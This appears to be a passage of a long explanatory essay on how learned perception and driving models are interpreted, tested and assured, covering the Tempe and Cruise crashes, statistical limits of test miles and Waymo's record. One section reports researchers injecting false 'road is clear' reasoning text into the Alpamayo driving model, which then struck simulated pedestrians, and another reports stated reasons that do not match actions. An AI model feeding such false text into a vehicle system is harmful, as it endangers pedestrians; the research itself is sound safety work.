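Interpretability research tries to make such models readable after training. For years its best-known tool was the saliency map, which colours the parts of an image that most affect the output. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018), Julius Adebayo and colleagues tested methods for producing these maps by replacing a network's trained parameters with random ones, which erased everything it had learned. Some popular methods still produced nearly the same maps. These maps mostly traced the edges in the image, so they would have looked just as convincing for an untrained network. Other methods passed the test, but even a correct map shows only where the important pixels are. It can highlight a pedestrian without showing how the network used those pixels to detect one.

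More recently, researchers have looked for meaningful quantities inside the model and changed them to see what happens. In *Mechanistic Interpretability for Steering Vision-Language-Action Models*, Häon, Stocking and colleagues (2025) treat each layer as a sum of many fixed lists of numbers, weighted according to the input. They found which words each list most favoured, chose groups of lists whose words related to being slow, fast, low or high, and set the weights of those groups to a high value while the robot worked.

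In simulation, a robot arm moved about 28 percent further per step on average with the "fast" groups than with the "slow" ones. On a real arm, with ten trials for each setting, the "slow" group produced the slowest movements and the "low" group the lowest, while the "fast", "high" and random groups had little effect. Häon and colleagues suggest that "fast" and "high" made little difference because the arm's normal movements may already count as fast and high inside the model. They also found that the meaning of a group can shift between models and tasks, and that one group can cover both "slow and careful" and "slow and stuck". They identified what some parts of the model do, but an engineer could not rely on those parts doing the same thing in a new setting.

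*Not All Features Are Created Equal* (Grant, Zhao and Wang, 2026) came closer to explaining why robot models that succeed at more than 90 percent of tasks in a standard simulation often fail when someone moves an object by a few centimetres. The researchers recorded the internal activity of the model π0.5 during one task and inserted it while the robot faced a different scene with a different instruction. The model repeated the movements of the original task in 99.6 percent of 1,968 trials. In a test on a real arm, they moved the object 10 to 15 centimetres after making the recording. The recorded activity evidently represented a position rather than an object, because the arm went to the old position in all 50 trials and either closed on empty air or picked up whatever block was there.

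This is useful because it suggests that moving objects will cause trouble in other tasks too. But the researchers inserted the recording near the end of the network, close to where it outputs movement, so some repetition was to be expected. The effect was also much weaker in other models, at 57 percent for an earlier GR00T and 52 percent for SmolVLA. Ordinary testing had found the weakness before anyone explained it.

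The same study also shows that an approximate explanation can match nearly all of a model's internal activity and still leave out what the model needs to do its job. Grant and colleagues used a sparse autoencoder, a common tool that rewrites a model's internal activity as a combination of a small number of more meaningful features. When they averaged π0.5's activity over the 50 steps of a planned movement, the rewritten version captured over 95 percent of the variation in that average. But when they put this version back into the model, its success rate fell from 89.9 to 3.3 percent. Treating each step separately avoided the problem in π0.5, while SmolVLA worked either way.

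The tools may work on one model and not on another. Researchers can measure exactly how much a layer matters by swapping its activity and running the model again, but this is slow, so they often use a quick estimate. Wulff and Cangelosi found that the estimate closely matched the exact method for GR00T N1.7 but not for π0.5. In both models, swapping "left" and "right" in an instruction strongly affected the planned movements, whereas naming an object that was not in the scene had comparatively little effect. But knowing which layers respond to the word "left" is not enough to set an upper limit on how often the robot will go the wrong way.

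### Do the written reasons cause the driving?

Alpamayo's sentences seem to make the model easier to understand, and NVIDIA advertises them as a move beyond "black-box" path planning. If the car's path depended on the stated reason, the sentence would restore the kind of readable intermediate step that end-to-end design removed. NVIDIA's paper *Alpamayo-R1* reports that, in simulation, a model with written reasoning left the road 35 percent less often and had 25 percent fewer close encounters than one that only planned paths. But learning to write reasons could improve a model's driving even if no particular sentence affects a particular manoeuvre.

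The design does not force the path to follow the sentence. *Pruning Autonomous Driving VLAs* (2026) explains that the action expert uses everything the vision-language model has computed, including what it computed from the images and the car's recent motion as well as the text. The action expert could therefore plan a sensible path without using the sentence.

Nguyen and colleagues at Uber tested this by replacing only the text. On an empty simulated road, they repeatedly gave Alpamayo 1.5 a sentence about a car ahead. After 5.9 seconds, the simulated vehicle was 20 metres behind where it would otherwise have been. They then put an obstacle on the road and inserted text describing the road as clear. The vehicle hit a pedestrian near the kerb in all four trials and a pedestrian in the middle of the lane in three of four, although it had always stopped without the false text. The false text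 had no effect when the obstacle was a stopped car in the lane. The simulator's graphics differ from the real footage that NVIDIA trained on, which probably made the model rely on text more than it normally would. Nguyen and colleagues therefore treat the size of these effects as an upper limit.

The results for ORION, another driving model, were very different. Its text matched its driving more often than Alpamayo's did, and inserting a passage that had accompanied braking did shorten its planned path. But the same words in random order shortened the path just as much, and the single word "depicts", repeated, shortened it nearly twice as much. The text's effect therefore had nothing to do with its meaning. Anyone who had only compared ORION's reasons with its driving would have concluded that it was more trustworthy than Alpamayo.

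Manalu, Wazir and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Reasoning-Action Coupling in Driving Vision-Language-Action Models through Counterfactuals*, ran a similar test on recordings of real driving. They changed the meaning of the text, for example from "nudge left" to "nudge right", and subtracted the effect of a harmless rewording. Changing the meaning moved Alpamayo 1.5's path at most 19 percent as much as blanking out the cameras did, and the other three models responded less. They call this weak coupling, but losing all the cameras is an extreme comparison. The same change in meaning moved the end of Alpamayo's path by about two metres on average, which is enough to matter on a road.

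Manalu and colleagues also checked whether the unedited text described what the model then did. When Alpamayo 1.5's text mentioned going left or right, the path ended on that side in only 71 of 155 scenes, no better than chance. This probably makes the model look worse than it is, because on a road that bends right, a car can nudge left within its lane and still end up to the right of its original heading. Yu, Feng and Elbaum (2026), in *Drive the Thoughts*, avoided this problem by having people judge the path and the text in context. They first discarded a third of 150 Alpamayo 1.5 sentences as unreliable, mostly because they referred to things that were not there, such as a car ahead that was really in the next lane. The path matched 74 of the remaining 100 sentences.

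Yu and colleagues chose their scenes for variety, so these rates do not apply to everyday driving. For the 100 reliable sentences, 27 percent of the paths that contradicted the text were unsafe, compared with 3 percent of those that matched it. A mismatch therefore seems to be a useful warning sign, but a match does not prove that the sentence explains the path.

A model might also give a fitting reason without understanding cause and effect. In *CausalDriveBench*, Chembu, Rao and colleagues (2026) asked 13 models questions such as whether the car would still have gone ahead if the light had been red. The best model answered 70.6 percent correctly, and four did worse than chance. Models that answered better did not plan better paths for the changed situations, although a comparison of so few models could easily miss a modest relationship.

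Most plausibly, Alpamayo 1.5's text influences its path, especially when the images are ambiguous, but is only one influence among several. Coupling the path more closely to the text would make the text a better explanation, but it would also let a mistaken sentence cause a crash, as happened with the pedestrian near the kerb. Nguyen and colleagues describe this as a trade-off between faithfulness and robustness. Modular cars face the same trade-off, since their planners act on whatever the perception stage reports. But engineers can test a modular planner on lists of objects alone, whereas Alpamayo's action expert always has other information to draw on.

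### Readable models or reliable ones

Some researchers think explaining an unreadable model is the wrong goal. Cynthia Rudin, a computer scientist at Duke University, argued in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions and Use Interpretable Models Instead* (2019) that such explanations are bound to be partly wrong. If an explanation matched the model perfectly, it could replace the model. If it matches 90 percent of the time, it is wrong in the other 10 percent of cases, and the user does not know which ones.

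Rudin also denied that readable models have to be less accurate. Her main example was COMPAS, a secret commercial program that American courts use to estimate how likely a defendant is to reoffend. A list of three short rules about age, sex and previous offences predicted new arrests in Florida about as well. She expected that readable models would often match unreadable ones where the inputs are already meaningful quantities, such as a person's age.

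The philosopher Alex John London took the opposite side in *Artificial Intelligence and Black-Box Medical Decisions* (2019). Doctors prescribed aspirin for decades before anyone knew how it worked, and they still do not fully understand lithium, but trials showed that both drugs help. London concluded that careful evidence of accuracy and reliability matters more than an explanation, which can be persuasive but wrong.

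Neither position settles what to do about a pedestrian detector. Its inputs are pixels, and a single pixel means nothing. Nobody has found a short list of rules for recognizing pedestrians from pixels, which is why engineers use neural networks. Rudin's answer for images is a network that compares parts of a new picture with parts of its training pictures. In *This Looks Like That* (2019), she, Chaofan Chen and colleagues used one to identify bird species almost as accurately as ordinary networks, and the network could show which beak or wing it had matched. But a neural network still computes the similarity, so a user who sees which parts it matched cannot predict what it will match next. Adrian Hoffmann and colleagues found in 2021 that changes a person would hardly notice, such as those from image compression, could disrupt the matches.

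London's position would let engineers use the detector without reading it, provided they had enough evidence that it works. For a drug, a trial with thousands of patients may be enough, partly because doctors can watch for side effects and stop the treatment. A driverless car must fail much less often, and has nobody to stop it when something goes wrong. Engineers who don't read the model therefore need far stronger evidence from testing, or independent protection against its mistakes.

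Rudin's argument is much stronger for the decision that follows perception. Once a car has estimates of distance and speed, the inputs are meaningful and simple rules can work well, as SMIRK's four-second threshold does. A modular car can use a network to find the pedestrian and readable code to decide when to brake. A purely end-to-end car lacks that readable code, even though engineers already knew how to write rules for braking, unlike rules for recognising a pedestrian.

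## How a perception error becomes a movement

Even a perfectly readable braking rule acts on whatever the detector outputs. If the detector labels a pedestrian as a lamp post, the car follows the rule correctly and does not brake. Such a mistake in a photo-sorting program affects only one photograph, but in a sensory-motor loop it changes how the machine moves and therefore what it senses next. A car that misreads a lane marking and drifts towards the kerb then sees the road from an angle that is rare in its training data, so it is more likely to misread the next marking too.

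A car's cameras take many pictures a second, but a mistake in one picture is often repeated in the next because successive pictures are nearly identical. If a detector missed a pedestrian in one picture out of a hundred, and every miss were independent, it would miss the same person five times in a row only once in 10 billion tries. In practice, whatever caused the first miss, such as a dark coat against a dark hedge, is usually still there in the fifth picture, so five misses in a row are more likely than that. Labels that keep changing, like those Burton and colleagues found in their video frames, cause a different problem, because the car may need a steady label to predict where someone is going.

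### What a tenth of a second costs

At 50 kilometres an hour a car travels 13.9 metres a second, so it covers about 1.4 metres for every tenth of a second that its software misclassifies what is ahead. Suppose a pedestrian steps out 20 metres ahead and the car brakes hard, at 7 metres per second squared. Its braking distance is its speed squared divided by twice the deceleration, or 13.9² / 14, which is about 13.8 metres. If the car brakes at once, it stops about 6 metres short of the pedestrian. If the software takes 0.4 seconds to classify the pedestrian correctly before the car brakes, it stops less than a metre short.

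After that, each further tenth of a second matters much more. With a delay of 0.5 seconds the car hits the pedestrian at about 11 kilometres an hour, with 0.6 seconds at about 20, and with a full second at about 37. The impact speed rises steeply because a braking car loses the second half of its speed in the last quarter of its braking distance. A program can relabel a photograph later, but correcting a label after the collision doesn't help the pedestrian.

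### Compounding errors

Ross and Bagnell (2010), in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning*, studied how much harm the loop can add when a program learns to copy an expert's actions from recordings. Suppose the program makes T decisions in a row, and the harm from each is scored from 0 (none) to 1 (the worst possible). If the program chooses a different action from the expert with probability e in the recorded situations, its expected total harm exceeds the expert's by at most e × T². If mistakes didn't affect later decisions, the limit would be e × T.

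For a minute of driving at ten decisions a second, T is 600. With one mistake in 10,000 decisions, e is 0.0001. The limit is 0.0001 × 600 × 600 = 36 if errors compound, and 0.0001 × 600 = 0.06 if they do not.

T appears twice because a longer drive gives the program more chances to make its first mistake and more decisions to get wrong afterwards. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010) explain in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning* that after one mistake the program may face situations completely unlike those in the expert's recordings. The first mistake comes halfway through the minute on average, so a program that never recovered would have a total cost of about 18. They also cite an example by Kääriäinen, in which a program predicts each item in a sequence from its own previous prediction. With the same T and e, his formula gives about 17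 mistakes.

The bound is a worst-case limit, so it does not predict that a real car will incur a cost of 36. In most driving, a driver can correct a slight steering error a moment later. The cost is also not a count of crashes. *Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning* (2020) notes that the excess cost can never be more than T, so the squared formula adds no information when the error rate is above one in T. The bound does show that a low error rate on recorded driving cannot, by itself, guarantee good driving.

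Ross and Bagnell's remedy was to let the program influence which situations it trains on. DAgger, a later method by Ross and colleagues, starts by training a program on the expert's recordings. The program then drives, makes mistakes and gets into situations that the expert would have avoided. The expert states what to do in each situation, and the developers add these answers to the training data and train a new program on all of it. They repeat this many times, so the data come to include the program's own mistakes and how to recover from them. DAgger outperformed earlier methods in a racing game and in Super Mario Bros., where a crash harms no one, but on a real road somebody has to keep the half-trained program from hurting people.

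This training brings the limit down to roughly u × e × T, where e is now the error rate in situations the program itself gets into, and u is the most harm one wrong action can do if the expert takes over immediately afterwards. If a good driver could always get back on course within two seconds, or 20 decisions, u would be at most about 20 and the limit in the example would be 1.2. But if the wrong action sends the car off a cliff, even an expert cannot recover, so u can be as large as T and the limit is 36 again. *Toward the Fundamental Limits of Imitation Learning* proves that in the worst case, being able to question the expert does not help. *Reinforcement and Imitation Learning via Interactive No-Regret Learning* (2014) points out that DAgger also counts every disagreement with the expert equally, even near a cliff edge, where steering one way is harmless and steering the other way is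 fatal.

### Tests on recordings and tests in the loop

Engineers can test a driving model on recordings by comparing its output with what the human driver did. This is an open-loop test, because the model's output does not change the recording. A closed-loop test usually runs in a simulator. Only this kind of test can show errors compounding, because the model's output moves the car and so determines what the model receives next.

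Tests on recordings and tests of driving can disagree badly. *On Offline Evaluation of Vision-based Driving Models* (Codevilla et al., 2018) found that two models with the same prediction error on recordings could differ dramatically in how well they drove. Choosing more suitable recordings and error measures improved the match. In *Parting with Misconceptions about Learning-based Vehicle Motion Planning* (Dauner et al., 2023), which used a large collection of real driving, the model that best predicted the human driver's path received only the car's own motion and the centre line of its route, with no information about other road users. Ignoring traffic would be dangerous on the road, but it probably has little effect on the score in such a test because most recorded driving consists of following a lane without incident.

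The same problem affects robots as well as cars. Adigun, Camilli and colleagues (2021), in *Collaborative AI Needs Stronger Assurances Driven by Risks*, cite studies in which testing learned components on stored data uncovered fewer safety violations than testing them in the loop. They also simulated a robot arm that sorts objects on a conveyor belt next to a worker, using a neural network to detect the objects and the worker's hands. When a search program varied the conditions, raising the belt's speed from 0.1 to 0.5 metres a second led to a violation of the safety zone around the arm. A test on separate pictures would probably have missed this, because a single picture doesn't show how fast the belt is moving.

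### Tempe, 2018

On the evening of 18 March 2018, a woman pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona, away from any crossing. A Volvo running Uber's experimental driving system was approaching at 71 kilometres an hour, with a safety operator in the driver's seat. *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), the US National Transportation Safety Board's final report, reports that the car's radar detected her 5.6 seconds before impact, when she was about 107 metres away. The car could have stopped in about 28 metres within the limit Uber had set for automatic braking, but the software never classified her as a pedestrian.

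| Seconds before impact | Label | Predicted movement |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | Unknown object | Stationary |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the next lane |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Vehicle and unknown object, alternating | Stationary and along the next lane, alternating |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the next lane |
| 1.5 | Unknown object | Stationary, partly in the car's path |
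| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane, fully in its path |

NTSB's *Vehicle Automation Report* explains why the predictions stayed wrong for so long. The software predicted an object's path from its past positions and from a typical goal for its type, such as following the lane for a vehicle or a bicycle. It gave unknown objects no goal and treated them as stationary. Whenever an object's label changed, the software discarded the object's past positions. The woman's successive positions would have shown her walking towards the car's lane, but the software kept discarding them.

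The software planned to steer around the woman 1.5 seconds before impact, but 0.3 seconds later this was no longer possible. Uber had programmed the car to delay hard braking for one second in an emergency, because it worried that false alarms would make the car brake violently for no reason. The operator was supposed to take over during that second, but the car did not alert her. After that, the software was allowed to brake hard only if doing so would prevent the collision completely. Hard braking could no longer prevent it, so the car sounded an alert and began to slow gradually 0.2 seconds before impact. It hit the woman at 63 kilometres an hour, and she died at the scene.

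The recorded speeds imply that she was about 22 metres ahead when the one-second delay began. Police determined that the car could brake there at an average of 0.92 g, which would have stopped it in about 21 metres. Brakes take a moment to reach full force, so the car might still have hit her, but at a far lower speed.

Uber had also arranged for Volvo's own emergency brake to switch off whenever Uber's system was driving, partly because the two systems' radars could interfere. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of the woman's movement with its brake on. The car avoided her in 17 and hit her at under 16 kilometres an hour in the other three. Volvo had an interest in this result and assumed perfect sensors, but a track test by Thatcham Research in Britain also found that a standard car avoided the dummy or slowed significantly.

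That left the operator to intervene. For about a third of the time the car was moving, she had been looking down towards her phone, which was streaming a television show, and she looked up about a second before the impact. Prosecutors later charged her. The NTSB named her failure to watch the road as the probable cause and concluded that an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the crash or make it less severe. It also blamed Uber, which had removed the second operator from its cars and rarely checked on the one who remained, although research on vigilance made such a lapse predictable.

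### San Francisco, 2023

A Cruise robotaxi with nobody inside injured a pedestrian in San Francisco on 2 October 2023. Cruise (2024) published two investigations it had commissioned, one by the law firm Quinn Emanuel and one by the engineering consultancy Exponent. The pedestrian, a woman crossing against the signal, passed through the robotaxi's lane and stopped in the next one, where oncoming traffic blocked her way. A human driver in a Nissan then hit her at 35 kilometres an hour and later fled. The robotaxi hit her 2.9 seconds after the Nissan did.

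The robotaxi's software had tracked both the woman and the Nissan correctly, and its predicted paths for them were consistent with a collision between the two. But it compared those paths only with the robotaxi's planned route and did not check whether the woman and the Nissan might hit each other. Within a second of the first impact, it was tracking her only intermittently. The Nissan threw her into the robotaxi's lane, where she landed 0.78 seconds before the robotaxi hit her. The robotaxi sent its braking command only 0.25 seconds before impact, in response to an unidentified object in its way, and hit her at 30 kilometres an hour.

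Exponent concluded that this collision might have been unavoidable, and that a reasonable human driver would probably not have avoided it either. Koopman (2024), in *Anatomy of a Robotaxi Crash*, disagrees about the robotaxi, citing Exponent's own calculation that a braking command 0.78 seconds before the impact would have prevented contact. The pedestrian landed in the lane at that same moment, so a car that waited for her to land would have had no time to recognise her. But the Nissan had hit her in full view of the robotaxi's cameras more than two seconds earlier. A computer could have used those two seconds, whereas the two to three seconds that Exponent allows a human to respond to an unexpected hazard at night would have been too slow. Koopman's view is therefore more convincing if the standard is what a robotaxi could do, and Exponent's if the standard is an ordinary driver.

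The robotaxi ran over the woman and stopped with her underneath. The software chose its response based on where the car had been hit, which it determined from the tracking data. Just before the impact, the car's lidar sensors could detect only her raised leg, which was bent out towards the next lane, so the software classified the collision as a side impact. After a frontal collision, the car would have made an emergency stop and stayed there, but after this kind of side collision it was programmed to pull over to the outermost lane. It was already in that lane, but because of an error in its map, the software did not treat the spot as a stopping place.

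The car started moving again a twentieth of a second after stopping. It dragged the woman about 6 metres at up to 12 kilometres an hour, and might have dragged her 30 metres. It stopped because her body was interfering with a wheel, which the software classified as a fault in the car. One of its cameras had her legs in view throughout. Remote staff in Arizona connected within five seconds of the collision, when the car was already pulling over. Koopman argues that after such a collision the car should at least have waited for their permission before moving.

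Cruise designed the pullover to bring a car to a "minimal risk condition", the industry's term for a stable stop that reduces the risk of a crash. Here the car had already stopped, and the pullover meant to make it safe caused the harm. In the San Francisco power cut two years later, stopped cars blocked the emergency crews. Whether a car should stop or clear the road depends on what has just happened around it, so a perception error can also lead it to choose the wrong safe state.

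### Learned errors and written rules

In the Tempe crash, the classification was probably the inscrutable part. Perception software of this kind relies heavily on machine learning, and a record of changing labels does not explain why they changed. But people wrote the rules that turned those labels into a fatal crash. The rules discarded the object's earlier positions when its label changed, delayed braking by one second, and ruled out braking merely to soften an impact. A reviewer could have learned what would happen if the label kept changing by reading the tracking rule.

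Uber's corrections confirm this. It made the software keep an object's past positions when the label changes, accounted for pedestrians who cross outside crosswalks, phased out the delay, let the car brake to make a collision less severe, and left Volvo's emergency brake switched on. None of these changes required anyone to understand the classifier. It might still switch between labels, but doing so would cause less damage.

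The division is less clear for the Cruise crash. A learned model correctly predicted that the woman would leave the robotaxi's lane before the car arrived. Koopman objects that the car acted on that prediction by continuing to accelerate towards a person in a crosswalk. The published version of Exponent's report redacts much of the design of the perception and collision-detection software, so outsiders cannot tell how much of it was learned. The mislabelled map was an ordinary data error, and moving off without waiting for a human was an ordinary design choice. Cruise changed that behaviour in a recall that November so that its cars would stay put after similar collisions.

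Inscrutability still mattered, because engineers who cannot predict how often or how a detector will fail have to write rules that work even when it does. They could also add an independent guard, though Bloomfield and Rushby point out that a guard for a car usually needs learned perception too. Both cars had separate stages, so investigators could trace the error from one stage to the next. A purely end-to-end car might have had no tracking rule for Uber's engineers to find and rewrite. They would have had to retrain the whole model and test whether it still made the same mistake.

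## What testing and miles driven can prove

After engineers retrain a model to remove a mistake, they have to test whether the mistake is gone. The rarer the failure has to be, the more testing they need, and for fatal failures that means hundreds of millions of miles. Waymo has now driven about that far without a human driver, so its record shows what that much driving can and cannot prove.

### The rule of three

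Suppose a machine has the same probability p of failing on every trial, and no trial affects another. The chance that it gets through n trials without failing is (1 − p)<sup>n</sup>, which is very close to e<sup>−pn</sup> when p is small. Statisticians usually rule out any p for which this chance is less than 5 percent. Solving e<sup>−pn</sup> = 0.05 gives pn ≈ 3, so the highest failure rate they cannot rule out is about 3/n. After 3,000 trials without a failure, for example, they can claim with 95 percent confidence that the machine fails no more than once in a thousand trials on average.

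Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of RAND applied this to cars in *Driving to Safety* (2016). Americans had about 1.09 road deaths per 100 million miles, and 3 divided by that rate is 275 million miles. A hundred test cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would need twelve and a half years to cover that distance. Covering it without a death would show only that the cars are no deadlier than the average driver. A single death would raise the requirement to about 435 million miles. Measuring the death rate to within 20 percent would require observing about 96 deaths, which would take 8.8 billion miles at the human rate.

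This method is impractical for aircraft. To support a claim of one failure per billion hours, the rule of three requires three billion hours of flight, which would take a thousand aircraft flying without a break about 342 years.

### What prior knowledge adds

Regulators certify aircraft because engineers know much more about them than their test results show. Bayesian inference combines such knowledge with test results. An assessor starts with a prior, a judgement of how probable each possible failure rate is, and revises it as results come in. *Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing* (2019) warns that relying on a complete prior is risky. Nobody can justify a probability for every possible failure rate, and when tests have produced few failures or none, the made-up ones can determine the conclusion.

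Conservative Bayesian inference requires only a partial judgement from the assessor, such as 80 percent confidence that the failure rate is below one in a thousand. As *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* (2020) explains, the calculation then uses the complete prior that gives the least favourable result among all those that fit the judgement.

In the simplest version, the assessor is 90 percent confident that a design has no faults at all, and claims nothing about how bad any faults might be. Let s be the chance that a faulty design would run for n hours without failing. Its chance of running for 11n hours is then s<sup>11</sup>. If the machine has already run for n hours without failing, the probability that it will run for 10n more is:

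(0.9 + 0.1 × s<sup>11</sup>) / (0.9 + 0.1 × s)

The worst case lies between a very faulty design, which would probably have failed already, and one with an almost harmless fault, which would probably keep running. The formula reaches its lowest value, 92.7 percent, when s is about 0.78. The n failure-free hours therefore support a claim covering ten times as many future hours. The rule of three, which uses no prior, would give an upper bound of 30 failures for those future hours.

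| Prior confidence that the design has no faults | Lowest chance of 10n more hours without failure |
|---|---|
| 99% | 99.3% |
| 90% | 92.7% |
| 50% | 60% |
| None | No useful bound |

Most of this confidence comes from the prior, since the assessor who began at 90 percent gained less than three percentage points from the test. For cars, *Safety Case Templates for Autonomous Systems* (2021) concludes that relatively high prior confidence could reduce the required test miles to a feasible number, but somebody has to justify that confidence first.

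Engineers justify confidence in conventional software largely by reading its design, which they cannot do for a learned detector. They also know the detector has faults, since even SMIRK's requirements allow it to miss up to 7 percent of nearby pedestrians. *Demonstrating Software Reliability using Possibly Correlated Tests* (2022) likewise argues that engineers can aim only for "safe enough" in driving software, because it relies on imperfect machine learning. An assessor might still be fairly confident that the failure rate is low. But if that confidence comes from earlier tests, it is only more test data and should not be counted twice. A better source of confidence would be a guard that engineers can read and that limits the damage from the detector's mistakes.

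The same paper examines doubts about whether test miles are independent trials. Thousands of miles driven on the same streets by cars with the same software provide much less information than thousands of unrelated trials. In some of the paper's scenarios, a record with no failures supports less confidence than a record with a few. A plausible reason is that a long run without failures may only mean that the trials were too similar to cause one.

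### Starting small

Companies can also build confidence in stages, a strategy known as bootstrapping. They start with a few cars in an easy area and use each stretch of driving without a serious failure to justify a longer one. In the example above, a million miles without a serious failure would support the next 10 million, and the resulting 11 million would support another 110 million. Peter Bishop, Andrey Povyakalo and Lorenzo Strigini worked out the mathematics in *Bootstrapping Confidence in Future Safety Based on Past Safe Operation* (2022) and found the approach sound in the right circumstances.

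Koopman has long objected to companies using public roads to test whether their cars are safe, because other road users bear the risk without having agreed to it. The objection is strongest at the first stage, when there are no clean miles yet and the decision rests entirely on the prior, the company's initial confidence that the cars are safe. Starting with a small fleet limits how many people can be hurt, but the mathematics cannot establish whether that confidence was justified. Airliners also enter service in small numbers, but their makers can defend their prior by pointing to the design. A company with a learned driving model has less evidence of this kind, so the public takes more of the risk on trust.

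### Waymo's record

The best evidence that driverless cars can be safe is Waymo's crash record. By the end of June 2026, Waymo's cars had driven 271.3 million miles without a human driver in Phoenix, Los Angeles, Atlanta, Austin and the San Francisco Bay Area. The company counts crashes regardless of fault and compares them with those that average human drivers would have had over the same distance in the same places.

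| Type of crash | Expected with human drivers | Waymo |
|---|---|---|
| Any reported injury | about 1,024 | about 183 |
| Injury, vehicles colliding at a junction | 404 | 15 |
| Injury, front-to-rear collision | 169 | 88 |
| Injury to a pedestrian | 93 | 7 |
| Injury to a cyclist | 65 | 9 |
| Serious injury or death | about 58 | about 3 |

The reduction is 82 percent for all injury crashes and 95 percent for the most serious ones. Although there were only three serious crashes, the true reduction in them would still be at least about 85 percent after allowing for the usual statistical uncertainty. Waymo reported the same 82 percent reduction in injury crashes six months earlier, at 170.7 million miles.

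Waymo counts its own crashes using the reports that companies must file with the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US car-safety regulator. It publishes the report numbers so outsiders can check the count. For the human benchmark, Waymo's researchers start with police crash reports and traffic volumes from the counties where its cars drive. They keep only passenger vehicles on the relevant kinds of road, leaving out freeways, and give more weight to the areas where Waymo drives most. They also raise the human figure for injury crashes, because an estimated 32 percent of those crashes are never reported to the police.

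These choices change the size of Waymo's reduction but don't account for all of it. Without the correction for unreported crashes, the human rate would fall from 3.77 to about 2.56 injury crashes per million miles, and Waymo's rate of 0.67 would still be 74 percent lower. Location matters more. The human benchmark is 6.71 in San Francisco and 2.49 in Los Angeles, so Waymo's reduction is 90 percent in San Francisco and 65 percent in Los Angeles. San Francisco accounts for less than a third of the miles but about 500 of the 841 injury crashes that Waymo estimates it avoided, so an error in that city's benchmark would noticeably change the total. The average human driver is also a modest standard, because the average includes people who are drunk, tired or looking at a phone.

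The method comes from peer-reviewed studies, mostly by Waymo's own researchers. The largest covered more than 56 million miles and found 85 percent fewer crashes with suspected serious injuries and 92 percent fewer with injured pedestrians, according to eWeek's *Waymo’s Safety Stats Are So Good*. In a study with the reinsurer Swiss Re, Luigi Di Lillo and colleagues (2024) used insurance claims instead of police reports and found 88 percent fewer property-damage claims and 92 percent fewer injury claims over 25.3 million miles. Waymo took part in that study too, but because the two sources agree, a quirk in police reporting is unlikely to explain the result.

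Deaths are still too rare to measure. At the rate Kalra and Paddock used, a fleet as dangerous as the average driver would have about three deaths in 271 million miles on average, and a 5 percent chance of none. Which deaths to count is also debatable. In January 2025 a speeding driver in San Francisco hit a group of stopped vehicles, including an empty Waymo car, and killed a person in another of them. Waymo's method counts every crash in which its car was hit, but that death is not evidence of how the car drives.

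Diess thought that even driverless cars ten times less deadly than human drivers would fall far short. Showing that improvement would take 2.75 billion miles without a death, which is more than a decade of driving at Waymo's recent pace of roughly 200 million miles a year. Companies therefore also track warning signs that occur more often than deaths, known as safety performance indicators.

Few other companies have published enough to compare. In April 2023 Cruise reported that, over its first million driverless miles, its cars had been in 54 percent fewer collisions than human drivers in a similar setting. Six months later one of its cars dragged a pedestrian along a San Francisco street. The crash doesn't contradict the earlier figure, because a million miles without a particular failure can rule out only a rate above three per million miles, and crashes like that one could be unacceptable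 even at a far lower rate.

### Roads and weather the record left out

A bound from past miles applies to future miles only if the two are alike. Quartz (2026) notes that Waymo's cars drive only on city roads the company has already mapped, so the record cannot support a claim about unmapped country roads.

Even within a familiar city, a fault can stay hidden until the right conditions arise. In 2026 Waymo recalled 3,791 cars because they might slow down for standing water on a fast road and then drive into it. According to NHTSA, the recall covered software going back to March 2022, so the fault may have been there for most of Waymo's driverless miles. Flooded fast roads are rare, and those miles included too few of them to reveal the problem earlier. Waymo first restricted driving in bad weather and updated its maps while it worked on a permanent fix.

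Less than two months later, Waymo recalled 3,871 cars after some had entered closed construction zones on freeways at full speed, according to InsideEVs' *Waymo Just Recalled A Bunch Of Robotaxis*. The human benchmark excludes freeways, so the published comparison could not have shown whether the cars were ready for them.

### The school buses

When an American school bus picks up or drops off children, it flashes red lights and extends a stop sign, and other drivers must stop and wait until the bus retracts the sign. On 22 September 2025 someone filmed a Waymo car in Atlanta driving around a bus while children were getting off. NHTSA opened an investigation on 17 October and judged that other incidents were likely, because the fleet was covering about two million miles a week.

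Public schools in Atlanta recorded six school bus safety violations by Waymo vehicles, and the Austin school district documented 19, including one in which a car stopped briefly and then drove on while a student was crossing, according to Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026).

Waymo explained the cause in its recall filing, NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025). Its software had long included a feature that keeps the car from blocking priority vehicles such as buses, and that feature had not caused this behaviour before. A release dated 20 August 2025 changed how the software predicts what other road users intend to do. After that, the software sometimes classified a car waiting for a school bus as blocking the bus or another priority vehicle, and drove the car on to clear the way. Bloomfield and Rushby call this kind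 of event a system failure, in which parts that each work as intended combine to do something dangerous.

Waymo's engineers found the problem in October, and the company installed a fix on all affected cars between 5 and 17 November. The Austin district counted five more violations after Waymo wrote to it on 5 November, though some may have involved cars that did not yet have the fix. The district demanded that the cars stay off the road during school travel hours, as School Transportation News' *Waymo Driverless Vehicles Continue to Illegally Pass School Buses* reported, and Waymo refused. In early December Waymo announced a recall of 3,067 cars but said it believed its recent fixes were sufficient. By mid-January the district's count had reached 24.

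The November fix was meant to stop the car from deciding by itself to move on, but the immediate cause of one of the January incidents was a remote agent's mistake. NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) reports that an empty Waymo car in Austin stopped correctly for an oncoming bus on the morning of 12 January. It then sent remote assistance a query about whether this was a school bus with active signals. An agent in Michigan answered "No", and the car drove past the extended stop arms. Nobody was hurt. The NTSB's preliminary report does not determine the probable cause.

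Five human drivers passed the same bus, so a Waymo car may be no worse than the drivers around it in this respect. But each of those drivers decided separately, whereas a fault in Waymo's software can recur in thousands of cars until the company corrects it.

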